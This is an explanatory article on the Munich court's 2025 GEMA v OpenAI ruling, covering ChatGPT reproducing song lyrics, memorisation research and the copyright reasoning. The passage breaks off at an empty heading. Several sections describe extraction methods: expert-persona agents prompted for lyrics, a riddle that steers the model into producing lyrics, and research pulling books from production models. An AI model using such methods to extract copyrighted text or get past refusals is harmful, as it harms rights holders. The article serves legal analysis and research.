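# GEMA v OpenAI: who is liable when ChatGPT reproduces song lyrics

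## What was the dispute, and who won?

*GEMA v OpenAI* is a German copyright case about song lyrics in answers from ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. On 11 November 2025 the Landgericht München I (Munich Regional Court I, or LG München I) held two OpenAI companies liable because ChatGPT had given out the lyrics of nine German songs in reply to short, ordinary questions. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that the person who types a question is responsible for the answer. OpenAI has appealed. The judges' full reasons are public in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), roughly "unlawful reproduction through memorisation of works in and by an AI language model".

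### The parties and the songs

GEMA is a collecting society. Composers, lyricists and music publishers entrust their rights to it, and it grants licences, collects the fees and pays the money out. Its full name is Gesellschaft für musikalische Aufführungs- und mechanische Vervielfältigungsrechte, according to the law firm CMS's overview, *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA says in its press release on the ruling, *Europe’s first landmark ruling on AI*, that it has more than 100,000 members.

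For this lawsuit, GEMA supplemented its standard contracts in late 2024 with special agreements with the lyricists and publishers of the nine songs. The lyricists gave it the exclusive right to use the lyrics in AI systems, expressly including training and chatbot answers. OpenAI argued that these contracts were invalid and the chain of rights was incomplete. LG München I accepted the contracts, so GEMA could sue in its own name.

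German courts remove the parties' names from published judgments, but another law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, identifies the defendants as OpenAI Ireland Ltd and OpenAI LLC. The American company offered ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area from its launch on 30 November 2022 until the Irish company took over on 14 December 2023. The American company still offers the iPhone and iPad app. The court treated both companies as operators of the language model and the chatbot built on it. They kept the models on servers at several sites in the European Economic Area, including one in Germany. German law governed the copyright claims because GEMA sought protection in Germany.

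The nine songs range from a Herbert Grönemeyer hit to a children's song about Christmas baking:

| Song | Meaning of the title | Lyrics by |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos" | Breathless | Kristina Bach |
| "36 Grad" | 36 Degrees | Thomas Eckart, Inga Humpe, Peter Plate, Ulf Leo Sommer |
| "Bochum" | (a city in the Ruhr) | Herbert Grönemeyer |
| "Männer" | Men | Herbert Grönemeyer |
| "Über den Wolken" | Above the Clouds | Reinhard Mey |
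| "Junge" | Boy | Jan Vetter |
| "Es schneit" | It's Snowing | Rolf Zuckowski |
| "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" | In the Christmas Bakery | Rolf Zuckowski |
| "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" | How Lovely That You Were Born | Rolf Zuckowski |

Nobody disputed that the data OpenAI used to train its models included all nine lyrics. The case concerns two of those models, 4 and 4o. OpenAI withdrew model 4 from the German chatbot service on 30 April 2025, during the case, and presented model 5 that August. At the hearing the parties disagreed about whether the newer versions also infringe, according to Klos (2025), who covered the judgment for the trade publication JUVE Patent.

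### How a prompt becomes an answer

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that together turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. ChatGPT lets users interact with such a model through a chat window. The user's request is called the prompt, and the chatbot's reply is called the output.

Software splits the training texts into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each distinct token a number. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to capture how the tokens relate to one another. Afterwards, the developer trains the model further on sample prompts with ideal answers, and human reviewers compare different answers for qualities such as clarity and politeness.

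When somebody types a question, the following happens:

1. Software splits the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning and its position in the sentence.
2. The vectors pass through many layers of calculation. A component called the attention mechanism works out how much weight each part of the prompt should have.
3. The result is a score for each candidate for the next token. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 100%.
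4. The system picks one token. With a setting called temperature at zero it always takes the most probable. At higher settings less probable tokens come up more often, which makes the answers more varied and less predictable.
5. The system adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole calculation again, until the answer is complete.

No step in this process opens a file containing the lyrics of "Männer", but a model can still reproduce a training text more or less word for word. This tends to happen when the text occurred often in the training data and always in the same form, for instance because many websites carried it. Each next word then gets a very high probability. Small differences in that probability matter a great deal over the length of a song. If each token has a 90% chance of being right, a run of 100 correct tokens occurs about once in 38,000 attempts, compared with more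 than once in three at 99%.

Memorisation means that a model's parameters allow training text to be reproduced. The parties agreed on much of how this works but drew opposite conclusions. GEMA argued that the probabilities for memorised lyrics are often close to 100%, so the chatbot works like a database for these texts. OpenAI replied that no such probabilities exist in the model until a prompt starts the calculation, and that the operator cannot know beforehand what a given prompt will produce. The court, LG München I, left open how memorisation works in detail. It considered it sufficient that the lyrics were in the training data and appeared in recognisable form in the output.

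### Two rights and two infringements

Copyright is a bundle of separate exclusive rights, and two of them decided this case.

The reproduction right is the author's exclusive right to make copies. It is set out in section 16 of the German Copyright Act, which implements Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive, the EU's 2001 copyright directive. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, defines a copy as any physical fixation of a work that can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or with the help of a device. An MP3 file is therefore a copy of a recording, even though compression discards some of the data, and a thumbnail is a copy of a photograph. The copy can also be temporary. The Court of Justice of the European Union has applied the right to fragments of a broadcast that pass through a satellite decoder's memory.

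Making a work available to the public means giving people access to it at a place and time they each choose. Section 19a of the German Copyright Act and Article 3 of the EU's InfoSoc Directive cover this. The infringement consists of providing access, whether or not anyone uses it. For example, a streaming service makes a film available once the film is in its catalogue, even before anyone watches it.

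One ChatGPT answer can infringe both rights. They need separate treatment because German courts do not apply the same test of responsibility to each.

LG München I found infringements at two points in the system, one of them inside the models. The lyrics were fixed in the parameters of models 4 and 4o so that they could be reproduced, and the court classed this as copying. German and EU law contain an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works for information such as patterns and trends. In the court's view, this exception covers the copies a developer makes to assemble training data, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model.

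OpenAI also infringed copyright when ChatGPT's answers included recognisable lyrics, because this copied the lyrics again and made them available to the public.

The discussion below covers ChatGPT's answers, because the parties disputed who is responsible for them. OpenAI never argued that GEMA had sued the wrong party over the copies inside the models, as the court noted at paragraph 220. It would have been hard to name anyone else, since users play no part in training. But the user who asks for an answer could also be responsible for it.

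The two findings depend on each other. The court established that the models had memorised the lyrics by comparing ChatGPT's answers with the originals, and it then gave the memorisation as one reason why OpenAI was responsible for the answers. Readers therefore need some understanding of memorisation to follow the ruling on the answers. The reasoning is not circular, because the court treated the answers as evidence of memorisation in the first step and as the infringement itself in the second.

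### What each side argued about the answers

GEMA argued that every answer containing lyrics creates copies in the working memory of the user's device and in the chat history on OpenAI's cloud servers, and that OpenAI makes those copies. It said ChatGPT is an information system whose content OpenAI shapes, because OpenAI trained the models on these lyrics. A neutral copying service such as an internet recorder, by contrast, stores whatever its customer selects. GEMA also argued that OpenAI itself gives the public access to the works, and that ChatGPT differs from a search engine because users no longer need to visit the original website.

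OpenAI argued that a generative model produces something new and independent each time. It said the user alone makes the copy, because the user directs the process through the prompt and the software is only a tool. OpenAI also denied making the lyrics available, saying it holds no version of them ready for retrieval. If the court rejected these arguments, OpenAI wanted it to adjust the liability rules for providers of general-purpose tools, as courts had already done for search engines and platforms.

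ChatGPT answers only when prompted, and the two sides disagreed about whether the user or OpenAI determines what the answer contains. That depends a good deal on how much the user supplies. GEMA's lawyers had used short, open prompts such as "What are the lyrics of 'Männer'?", which give a title but none of the protected text. OpenAI argued that GEMA had still provoked the outputs by trying its prompts repeatedly and by setting up some of the chatbots as experts on song lyrics.

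### From the warning letter to the judgment

GEMA first wrote to OpenAI's parent company on 19 December 2023 to point out that GEMA's website reserved the rights in its repertoire against text and data mining. On 6 November 2024 its lawyers sent the defendants a formal warning letter, the usual step in Germany before a copyright suit. GEMA sued on 13 November, according to CMS. Etteldorf (2025) reported in *Collecting society files model lawsuit against OpenAI to clarify remuneration rights* that GEMA presented the suit as the first by a European collecting society against OpenAI, and as a way to get the courts to clarify whether OpenAI must pay for using its repertoire. The aim of clarifying the law probably explains why GEMA sued over only nine lyrics despite its large repertoire. OpenAI instead called the suit an abuse, meant to force a licensing model on it. The court disagreed because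 stopping unlicensed use is part of a collecting society's job.

The hearing took place on 29 September 2025. Klos (2025), in *Munich hears first ever case over licences for generative AI*, written that day, expected one of the main issues to be whether the provider or the user makes the end product. The presiding judge, Elke Schwager, spent more than an hour introducing the case, and Klos later wrote that it was already becoming apparent that GEMA would do well. The court ruled six weeks after the hearing. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court (file number 6 U 3662/25 e), which MLex covered in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*. The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the music site laut.de published *KI-Urteil* (2026).

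GEMA won most of what it had asked for. LG München I ordered both OpenAI companies to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in their models and to stop copying them and making them available in ChatGPT's answers. The companies must also disclose the extent of the use and the revenue from it, and they owe damages in an amount still to be settled. The court held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for these outputs. It said this could change if a user provokes an output by steering the chatbot towards the protected content, but found that GEMA's simple prompts had not done so. GEMA lost its claim that ChatGPT violated the lyricists' personality rights by putting their names to altered versions of their texts. OpenAI bears 80% of the costs and GEMA 20%, which roughly reflects how much each side won. The ruling is not final while the appeal is open.

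Both sides described the result in terms that suited them. GEMA announced that the way OpenAI runs ChatGPT violates European copyright law, a broader claim than the ruling itself, which covered nine lyrics and two models. In the statement that Klos quotes, OpenAI stressed that the decision concerned "a limited set of lyrics" and left its millions of German users unaffected. That is accurate for the court's orders, but very little of the reasoning depends on these particular songs. It seems to apply to any protected text that OpenAI trained on and that a simple prompt can reproduce. In *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, a summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meese (2025) likewise called the decision a strong signal despite its narrow subject.

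## How did GEMA show that ChatGPT reproduces the lyrics?

GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics, saved the answers as screenshots and compared them with the originals. They could not inspect the models, so they had to infer what the models contained from the answers. LG München I accepted that inference, and most of the judgment relies on it.

### The tests

The main exhibit contains one chat for each of the nine songs. The lawyers drew on five German prompts, which read in translation:

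- "What are the lyrics of [song title]?"
- "Who wrote the lyrics?"
- "What is the chorus of [song title]?"
- "Please also give me the first verse."
- "Please also give me the second verse."

The lawyers used several accounts to test ChatGPT with model 4 and, separately, model 4o through custom agents. These agents are versions of the chatbot that a paying customer can configure for a particular purpose. The lawyers told each agent that it was an expert on song lyrics, knew all the lyrics artists had written and could reproduce them correctly and in full. OpenAI called this provocation, though the instructions contained none of the lyrics.

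The lawyers switched off web search in the agents, and ChatGPT ran no search in any of these chats. If it had searched, it could have copied the words from a lyrics website, and a match would not have been evidence about the model.

The lawyers made further queries about all nine songs. In some, they asked again for the lyrics or the chorus. In others, they asked for the guitar chords, and then for the lyrics if ChatGPT returned only chords.

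Every answer in the main exhibit departed from the original somewhere. For five songs ("Atemlos", "Bochum", "Junge", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist") the answers still contained so much of the text that the judges had no doubt about the match. For the other four they picked out the passages that ChatGPT had reproduced word for word, leaving aside punctuation and one variant spelling:

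| Song | Matching passage | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| "Männer" | First four lines of the first verse | 15 |
| "36 Grad" | Chorus | 25 |
| "Es schneit" | Chorus | 34 |
| "Über den Wolken" | First verse and chorus | about 74 |

The judges gave the word counts for "Männer" and "36 Grad". The other two figures come from counting the words in the passages printed in the judgment. ChatGPT had made up text around these passages. For example, it gave the correct chorus of "36 Grad" but then invented a verse when asked for the first one.

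The judges did not say how many times the lawyers tried each prompt or how often ChatGPT failed to produce the lyrics. OpenAI alleged repeated attempts and said the exhibits showed inconsistent answers. A few successes are enough to show that a model can reproduce a text, but estimating how often ordinary users receive lyrics would also require counting the failures. Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that researchers have hardly studied how often language models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to make them do so.

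### Where does chance come in?

The parties then argued about what the answers prove. GEMA divided ChatGPT into two parts, the trained model and decoding. The model's parameters are fixed once training ends, so for the same input it always calculates the same list of probabilities for the next token. Decoding then picks a token from that list. GEMA argued that chance enters only during decoding, because OpenAI chose to build it in and could switch it off. If ChatGPT always picked the most probable token, the same prompt would always give the same answer.

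GEMA added that the built-in randomness hardly affects memorised text. A small calculation shows why this is plausible. If the correct next token has a probability of 99% and a single alternative has 1%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the 99% only to about 91%. But if ChatGPT has ten equally likely ways to introduce the lyrics, its introduction will vary at any temperature above zero. GEMA said it had seen the opening and closing remarks change from one answer to the next while the lyrics stayed largely the same.

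OpenAI rejected the division into two parts, saying its technology has no separate decoding algorithm that follows the model. In its account, the parameters reflect relationships between words across the entire training data, and no particular set of parameters represents a particular song. Probabilities for a sequence of words arise only when the system processes a prompt. Always choosing the most probable token can trap a model in repetitive loops, so OpenAI did not provide for that setting in ChatGPT's models. OpenAI also keeps adjusting the parameters after the first training, partly to prevent the reproduction of training texts. It classed nearly all the answers in the exhibits as hallucinations, meaning false or invented output, rather than as reproductions.

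Some undisputed facts favour GEMA on this point. Customers who use OpenAI's programming interface can request the probabilities before temperature and random selection affect them. The random selection depends on a number generator, which produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same value. These facts are hard to reconcile with the claim that calculating the probabilities and selecting from them cannot be separated.

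Lemley and Cooper, a law professor and a computer scientist, describe the technology much as GEMA did. They say that the model defines a fixed probability distribution and that outputs vary because of how the system selects tokens. But they note that further training changes the parameters, as OpenAI said. Differences in hardware or numerical precision can also change which token is most probable, and many commercial systems route prompts to different parts of a larger model.

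Training determines what probability the model gives a song's next word after a particular prompt. OpenAI was right that nobody can read off that probability without a prompt, but the prompt only selects which calculation the model performs. In the same way, a pocket calculator contains no entry for 417 × 38 until somebody types it in, yet its construction already determines the result.

Adi Haviv and colleagues, whose paper Lemley and Cooper discuss, make a more careful version of OpenAI's argument. They compare getting text out of a model to reconstructing an image from a brain scan. The scan may contain information about the image, but a second system has to turn it into something recognisable. They argue that prompts and prior knowledge likewise contribute too much for the output to prove what the model itself contains. Lemley and Cooper reply that the comparison fails because the model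 under study generates the text itself, without a second system.

GEMA also went too far in claiming that the models had memorised all nine lyrics completely and without changes, and that the random selection caused every error. One unlucky choice early in a verse can make the rest of it wrong. But when an entirely invented verse appears next to a perfect chorus, the simpler explanation is that the model had memorised the chorus and not the verse. The judges nevertheless wrote at paragraph 203 that training had transferred the lyrics into the parameters in full. For the four songs in the table, the exhibits support that only for the matching passages. In practice this makes little difference, since copyright also protects sufficiently original parts of a text and the court's order covers the lyrics "in whole or in part".

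### From matching text to memorisation

The judges did not have to settle most of this dispute. German civil courts weigh evidence freely, so the judges must be convinced but are not bound by a fixed scientific threshold. They accepted, based on computer science research, that models can contain training data and that it can be retrieved. They defined memorisation as training that does more than extract information from a text, so that the text itself ends up in the parameters.

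The court held that comparing the output with known training data can prove memorisation, provided the prompts are simple and the matching text is long enough. (If the training data are unknown, researchers can instead measure how certain the model is of its own output.) OpenAI admitted that it had trained on all nine lyrics, so the comparison was possible, and ChatGPT had returned them in recognisable form. Two other explanations still had to be ruled out: that the user had supplied the text, or that it had appeared by chance.

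On the first, OpenAI submitted an example to show that a user can steer ChatGPT into producing lyrics. It had given ChatGPT a riddle with thirteen tasks, each with a one-word answer. One task was to multiply six by six, and another asked for the surname of Manuel, Germany's goalkeeper in the 2014 World Cup victory (Neuer, which also means "new"). Together, the answers formed lines from the choruses of "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The judges agreed that such steering is possible but thought the example helped GEMA. Whoever wrote the riddle had to know every word in advance and devise a question for each, whereas GEMA's lawyers had typed a title.

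The judges wrote that the lyrics were too long and complex for ChatGPT's output to match them by coincidence (paragraph 175).

GEMA also argued that if a text goes into a system and the same text comes out, courts should presume that the system stored it unless the operator shows otherwise. The judges reached their finding without this presumption, which appears in the judgment only among GEMA's arguments. The legal website datenrecht.ch summarises the judgment as though the court had adopted it.

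### Could the match be a coincidence?

The ruling discusses chance in only two sentences, but researchers have since measured when a match proves memorisation. The usual minimum in this field is 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). A shorter match may only mean that the words were easy to predict or that the prompt had revealed them.

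"Über den Wolken" easily meets this standard, and so should any of the five longer answers that has an unbroken run of that length. The 34 words of "Es schneit" come close and may reach 50 tokens, because German words tend to split into more tokens than English ones. The 25 words of "36 Grad" and the 15 of "Männer" probably fall short. The titles also revealed a little of the text. All four lines of "Männer" begin with the title word, and eight of the 34 words in "Es schneit" are the title repeated.

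An experiment by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, shows how much length matters. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages on which the language model OLMo 2 32B had trained, and 5,000 comparable passages from entries dated after its training ended. The model could not have memorised the second group, so any match there must come from predictability. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued word for word:

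| Length of the continuation | Match on training text | Match on later text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For 10 tokens, the rate on later text was about a quarter of the rate on training text. For 50 tokens, it was close to zero, and the only match on later text was contaminated by material from before the cut-off.

The Munich judges did not mention a control of this kind in their reasons. GEMA could have asked ChatGPT for songs by the same lyricists that came out after the models were trained, to see how often it produced 15 correct words. The invented verses are a rough substitute, because ChatGPT had only the style and subject of a song to go on when it produced them, and they did not match the original. GEMA's prompts also made coincidence less likely than in the Wikipedia experiment, because ChatGPT received a title, while OLMo 2 received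 the 50 preceding tokens. It is hard to see how a model could guess the first four lines of "Männer", in order, from the word "Men". Still, the finding for that song rests more on the circumstances than on the length of the match.

Coincidence would not explain the matches even if the lawyers had tried each prompt many times. If a text has probability *p* of appearing in one attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If, for illustration, the lawyers had entered a prompt 50 times, a text with a probability of one in a thousand would have had about a 5% chance of appearing at least once. The lawyers obtained matching text for all nine songs. Lemley and Cooper regard even one success in a thousand attempts as strong evidence of memorisation in a properly designed test. OpenAI's complaint about repeated testing therefore does little to undermine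 the finding that the models contained the lyrics, though it may still matter to the question of responsibility.

Some researchers go further and treat reproduction as unreliable evidence that a text was in the training data, because models can complete, word for word, real texts they were not trained on. Cooper and colleagues reply that these researchers did not account for near-identical copies in the training data. The objection would have been weak in the GEMA case anyway, since OpenAI admitted training on the lyrics.

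Measurements on books also support GEMA's claim that some texts have probabilities close to 100%. In a 2025 experiment, Lemley, Cooper and others got Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to generate nearly the whole first *Harry Potter* novel from a short snippet of its opening. The text was a 99.2% match to the original. Throughout the book, given any 50 tokens, the model had a better than 95% chance of continuing with exactly the next 50, or an average of about 99.9% per token. But the same model reproduced nothing comparable from Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, even though Meta had trained it on that book too.

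Models memorise some works far more than others. Cooper and colleagues compared books in Llama's training data with later books by the same authors. The model had memorised more than half of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%) and *The Hunger Games* (53.3%), and nearly a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%), but almost nothing of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. Much of this memorised text would never appear in practice. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, the researchers could expect to obtain only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Some of the remaining passages are so improbable that producing one, at a thousand attempts per second, would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The lyrics in the Munich case were far easier to obtain, since people got them by typing ordinary questions.

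Part of the reason is that popular lyrics are repeated in the training data, which makes them more likely to be memorised. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research that also links memorisation to the size of the model, as the judges did. The result for nine well-known songs therefore cannot simply be extended to all of GEMA's repertoire, or to an obscure song that appears on one web page.

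There is also no reliable figure for how much of their training data models memorise overall. GEMA told the court that memorisation affects at least 1% of training data, while OpenAI called it a "rare bug". Published estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, and Lemley and Cooper caution that each estimate depends on the model, the data and how memorisation is measured.

Results for commercial chatbots are harder to interpret, because operators add filters and train their models to refuse. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that three leading models, including GPT-4o, refuse to give long verbatim excerpts from copyrighted works when asked directly. GEMA's agents ran on 4o and did produce lyrics, perhaps because songs are short or because the safeguards differed at the time. A model that refuses may still contain the text. In *Extracting books from production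 language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained large parts of copyrighted books from commercial systems, and they did not have to get past safeguards in two of the four systems they tested.

The claim in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book is unreliable. Cooper objects that it counts matches as short as five words and that the prompts may have revealed some of the text to the models. He published his criticism because people planning copyright suits had asked him about using the study as evidence.

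These experiments mostly used English prose, and none tested the nine German songs. They are also not fully independent confirmation, because Cooper co-wrote most of the papers reporting them and the Munich judges had relied on an earlier article of his to rule out chance. But the comparison with texts the model had never seen does not depend on anyone's authority. It supports the court's method for long matches and shows that future claimants should be careful with short ones.

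### Why memorised lyrics count as copies

After finding that the lyrics were in the models, the court had to decide whether they were legally copies. OpenAI argued that every earlier technology had an identifiable set of data representing the work, even if fragmented, and that a language model has none. The judges replied that the law does not require one, and compared the parameters to a type of JPEG that scatters an image's information across the file. People could also perceive the lyrics with the help of a device, since a chatbot, a screen and a simple question were enough. OpenAI also argued that the text had to be repeatable. The judges saw no such requirement, but said at paragraph 190 that GEMA's further queries would have met it.

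The court divided a model's life into three phases to decide how far the exception for text and data mining reaches: preparing the training material, training, and use. Only copies from the first phase qualify, because the exception allows copying *for the purpose* of analysing works. It provides no payment to authors, because lawmakers assumed that extracting mere information, such as grammar or common word combinations, does not affect the market for the work. Memorised lyrics serve no further analysis, and they affect the author's interests. OpenAI had also said that its models were not designed to reproduce training texts, which made it hard to claim that it made these copies for a permitted purpose.

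The judges also refused to extend the exception to memorisation by analogy, because authors would then bear, without payment, a risk that comes entirely from the operators. They added at paragraph 209 that if memorisation is technically unavoidable, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. This would affect far more than the nine songs, since training on any such work would then depend on a licence.

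OpenAI described each of ChatGPT's answers as an independent creation, and copyright does not forbid two people from independently writing the same thing. The court rejected this description because the models were reproducing texts they had memorised. It also relied on memorisation when it held that OpenAI gives the public access to the lyrics and controls the copying that takes place when ChatGPT answers.

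All these steps depend on the factual finding that the lyrics came from the models. They depend much less on whether the parameters are legally a copy, and the judges expressly said that making a work available to the public does not require a stored copy. An appeal court could therefore disagree about the parameters and still hold OpenAI liable for the answers.

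## Why did answers with invented lines still infringe?

All nine answers in GEMA's main exhibit differed somewhere from the original lyrics. OpenAI argued that some of the fragments ChatGPT got right, such as those from "36 Grad" and "Männer", were too slight for copyright to protect. It also argued that where ChatGPT had changed the words, the result was different enough from the original for anyone to use freely. LG München I rejected both arguments because it could still recognise at least one original element of the song in each answer.

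### Recognisable elements or overall impression

Under section 23 of the German Copyright Act, anyone who wants to publish or exploit an adaptation or other altered version of a work needs the author's consent, unless the new work keeps a "sufficient distance" from the old one. The judges did not have to decide whether the faulty answers were copies or altered versions, because under the case law of the Federal Court of Justice, every altered version fixed in physical form is also a copy. The InfoSoc Directive leads to the same result, because its reproduction right covers copying "in whole or in part".

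A court could measure the distance between the two texts by comparing the overall impression they give. Or it could pick out the creative elements of the older text, which express the author's free choices, and look for them in the newer one. LG München I looked for the creative elements (paragraph 243). It drew on rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) and on an opinion by Advocate General Maciej Szpunar in *Mio*, a furniture case that was still pending. Advocates general advise the CJEU, but their opinions do not bind it.

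The method matters when a chatbot mixes real lines with invented ones. Suppose ChatGPT places the 15 matching words of "Männer" in a text of 150 words. On the court's approach, the other 135 words, all invented, do not help OpenAI, even though they might well give a reader the impression of a different song. By the same logic, an answer consisting entirely of invented lines would not infringe copyright in the lyrics, even if ChatGPT presented it as the real song, because it would contain nothing recognisable from the original.

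German courts traditionally allow borrowing if the borrowed features fade beside what the new author has added. GEMA argued that only human creators can rely on this rule. The judges did not adopt that argument, but found that these answers did not keep a sufficient distance from the original lyrics. An operator could therefore still try the defence with a text that ChatGPT has altered more heavily.

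### What makes 15 or 25 words original?

Copyright protects part of a work only if that part is itself original. In *Infopaq*, a 2009 case about newspaper articles, the CJEU explained that single words are not creations, but that an author creates something by selecting, arranging and combining them. The extracts in that case were eleven words long, and the CJEU held that copying even so little can infringe if the extract expresses the author's own intellectual creation. Copyright therefore has no minimum length, and the Munich judges had to examine whether the wording of each short passage was original.

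The judges first considered the form of the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad", which has four lines of similar length, rhymed in pairs, with an opening phrase that returns halfway through. They then considered how it combines heat, music and dancing into a summer mood and treats the lack of a fan as part of the fun. The line about the volume of the music is both a command and a wish, and the last line reverses a common saying about how hard life is. The judges concluded that the writers had deliberately combined everyday language with a poetic point of view.

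The 15 words from "Männer" form four parallel lines, each made up of the title word, a verb and a word or short phrase that completes the statement. The judges regarded the plain, almost slogan-like language as a stylistic device. They found that the lines contrast outward strength with inner fragility, and that the songwriter had expressed this tension in an original and very compact way.

"Männer" is the more doubtful of the two. Starting each line with the same word is an old technique. The judges also praised the passage for drawing a modern, ambivalent picture of men, but that is an idea, and copyright protects only its expression. The choice of these four statements, their order and their brevity are probably enough under *Infopaq*. The protection covers little beyond the lines themselves, so another songwriter could still write about men who hide their feelings.

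The invented verses did not change the result for either song. OpenAI argued that the court should assess each answer separately, because the correct chorus of "36 Grad" and the invented verse came from two different prompts. The judges treated the chat as one output and held that the chorus remained recognisable in it. Separate assessment would have helped OpenAI little, because the answer with the chorus looks even more like a copy without the invented verse. In "Es schneit", ChatGPT repeated the correct chorus three times among its invented verses.

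GEMA lost its claim that ChatGPT had falsely attributed somebody else's work to the lyricists. The claim was harder to argue because the answers were still altered versions of the lyricists' own songs.

### The furniture ruling three weeks later

The CJEU decided *Mio* on 4 December 2025, together with a German case, *konektra*. In *Mio*, a Swedish manufacturer accused a retailer of copying its dining tables. In *konektra*, the Swiss maker of the USM Haller shelving system accused a German online shop of selling an identical system. According to the CJEU's press release *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), a court must determine whether the newer object recognisably reproduces creative elements of the older work. The overall visual impression and the older work's degree of originality are irrelevant. This confirms the method that the Munich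 judges had taken partly from the advocate general's opinion.

The law firm De Bandt explains in its summary of the ruling that an original work must not receive less protection than any other work. Once the four lines of "Männer" count as original, OpenAI therefore cannot argue that such a simple text deserves only weaker copyright protection.

Another part of *Mio* supports OpenAI, which had told the Munich court not to assume automatically that a fragment is original. Rosati (2025), in *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*, quotes the CJEU's similar statement that courts cannot presume an author's choices were creative. The Munich judges met this requirement for the four songs with short matches by analysing each passage. For the other five, they stated only in general terms that the lyrics were original and that ChatGPT had reproduced large parts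 of them. An appeal court might want more detail, but it would probably find something original in large parts of a song. Düsseldorf's regional court also described the creative elements at length when it applied *Mio* to an electric guitar, according to Mondaq's *The Fender Stratocaster before the Regional Court of Düsseldorf*.

Rosati criticises the CJEU for not saying who has to recognise the copied elements. An interior designer may notice similarities between two tables that other people miss. She expects the test to cause "endless chaos", and doesn't expect it to work any better for AI-generated outputs. The law firm D Young & Co also points out this gap. The gap hardly matters for GEMA's nine songs, since anyone who puts the texts side by side can see the matching lines, but it would matter if ChatGPT had paraphrased a verse or replaced every third word. The Munich judgment offers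 little guidance for such cases, because all four passages the judges analysed closely were word-for-word matches.

### Could ChatGPT have written the lines independently?

OpenAI argued that the usual standards for two authors who happen to write the same text do not fit a language model, because generating text partly at random is fundamentally different from every earlier way of creating content. The judges replied (paragraph 238) that the models were repeating memorised texts, so the answers were not independent of the originals, regardless of how the technology works.

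*Mio* supports this approach. In a footnote to its press release, the CJEU explains that independent creation would not infringe, but a court has to establish that it happened. The European IP Helpdesk (2025), an EU advice service, likewise says that independent creation excludes infringement only if it is proven, and that an abstract possibility is not enough. OpenAI's general account of how models generate text shows at most that independent creation was possible. To succeed, OpenAI would need evidence that ChatGPT could have produced these lines without having trained on them.

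### Quotation and pastiche

OpenAI also relied on exceptions that allow use of a work without permission. It could not use the exception for private copying, which is open only to natural persons, so only quotation and pastiche remained.

A quotation needs a purpose, and in a 2019 ruling the CJEU gave three examples: illustrating a statement, defending an opinion, or allowing an intellectual comparison between the work and what the person quoting it says. The Munich judges held that language models are structurally incapable of this kind of engagement and have no intention that a court could assess.

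This reasoning goes further than the case required. ChatGPT might be asked for an essay on how pop songs portray men and quote two lines of "Männer" to discuss them. If a model can never quote, that essay would infringe, although a student could lawfully write the same one. The judges also looked for the purpose in the model, which is odd because they held that OpenAI makes the copies. They could have relied on the narrower reason that ChatGPT gave GEMA's lawyers the lyrics they asked for, with no discussion for the lyrics to illustrate.

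The judges took a similar view of pastiche, which the InfoSoc Directive lists alongside parody and caricature. They said pastiche requires artistic engagement with the earlier work. In their view, a model cannot engage this way because it has no personality to express, and the lawyers' simple prompts had no artistic content either.

The CJEU defined pastiche five months later, on 14 April 2026, in *Pelham*. That case was about a hip-hop song in which a producer had looped two seconds of rhythm from Kraftwerk's 1977 track "Metall auf Metall". The Munich judges had cited the advocate general's opinion in *Pelham*, but only on whether copied elements remain recognisable. On pastiche, they followed the German Federal Court of Justice, which had asked the CJEU what the term means.

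The CJEU's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026) defines a pastiche as a work that evokes an existing one but is noticeably different from it. It uses some of the existing work's characteristic elements to enter into an artistic or creative dialogue that is recognisable as such. This can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or a humorous or critical treatment. Hidden imitation and plagiarism do not qualify, and the exception does not cover every creative use. The CJEU sent the Kraftwerk dispute back to the Federal Court of Justice to decide on this basis.

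*Pelham* undermines part of the Munich reasoning. A pastiche need only be recognisable as one to a person familiar with the original, so nobody has to prove that the user intended it. A model's lack of personality or intention therefore seems a poor reason to rule out the exception. GEMA could reply that the definition covers "creations" and that a text without a human author is not one. If a user asks ChatGPT for a parody of "Männer", a court would probably now have to look at the resulting text before deciding whether the exception applies.

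The nine answers would still fail under even a generous reading of *Pelham*, which requires some visible dialogue with the original. Commentators have welcomed the ruling as a victory for artistic reuse, according to Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue*. ChatGPT presented its answers as the actual lyrics, so someone who knows "36 Grad" would take the invented verse for a mistake, not a comment on the song.

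### Did the songwriters consent?

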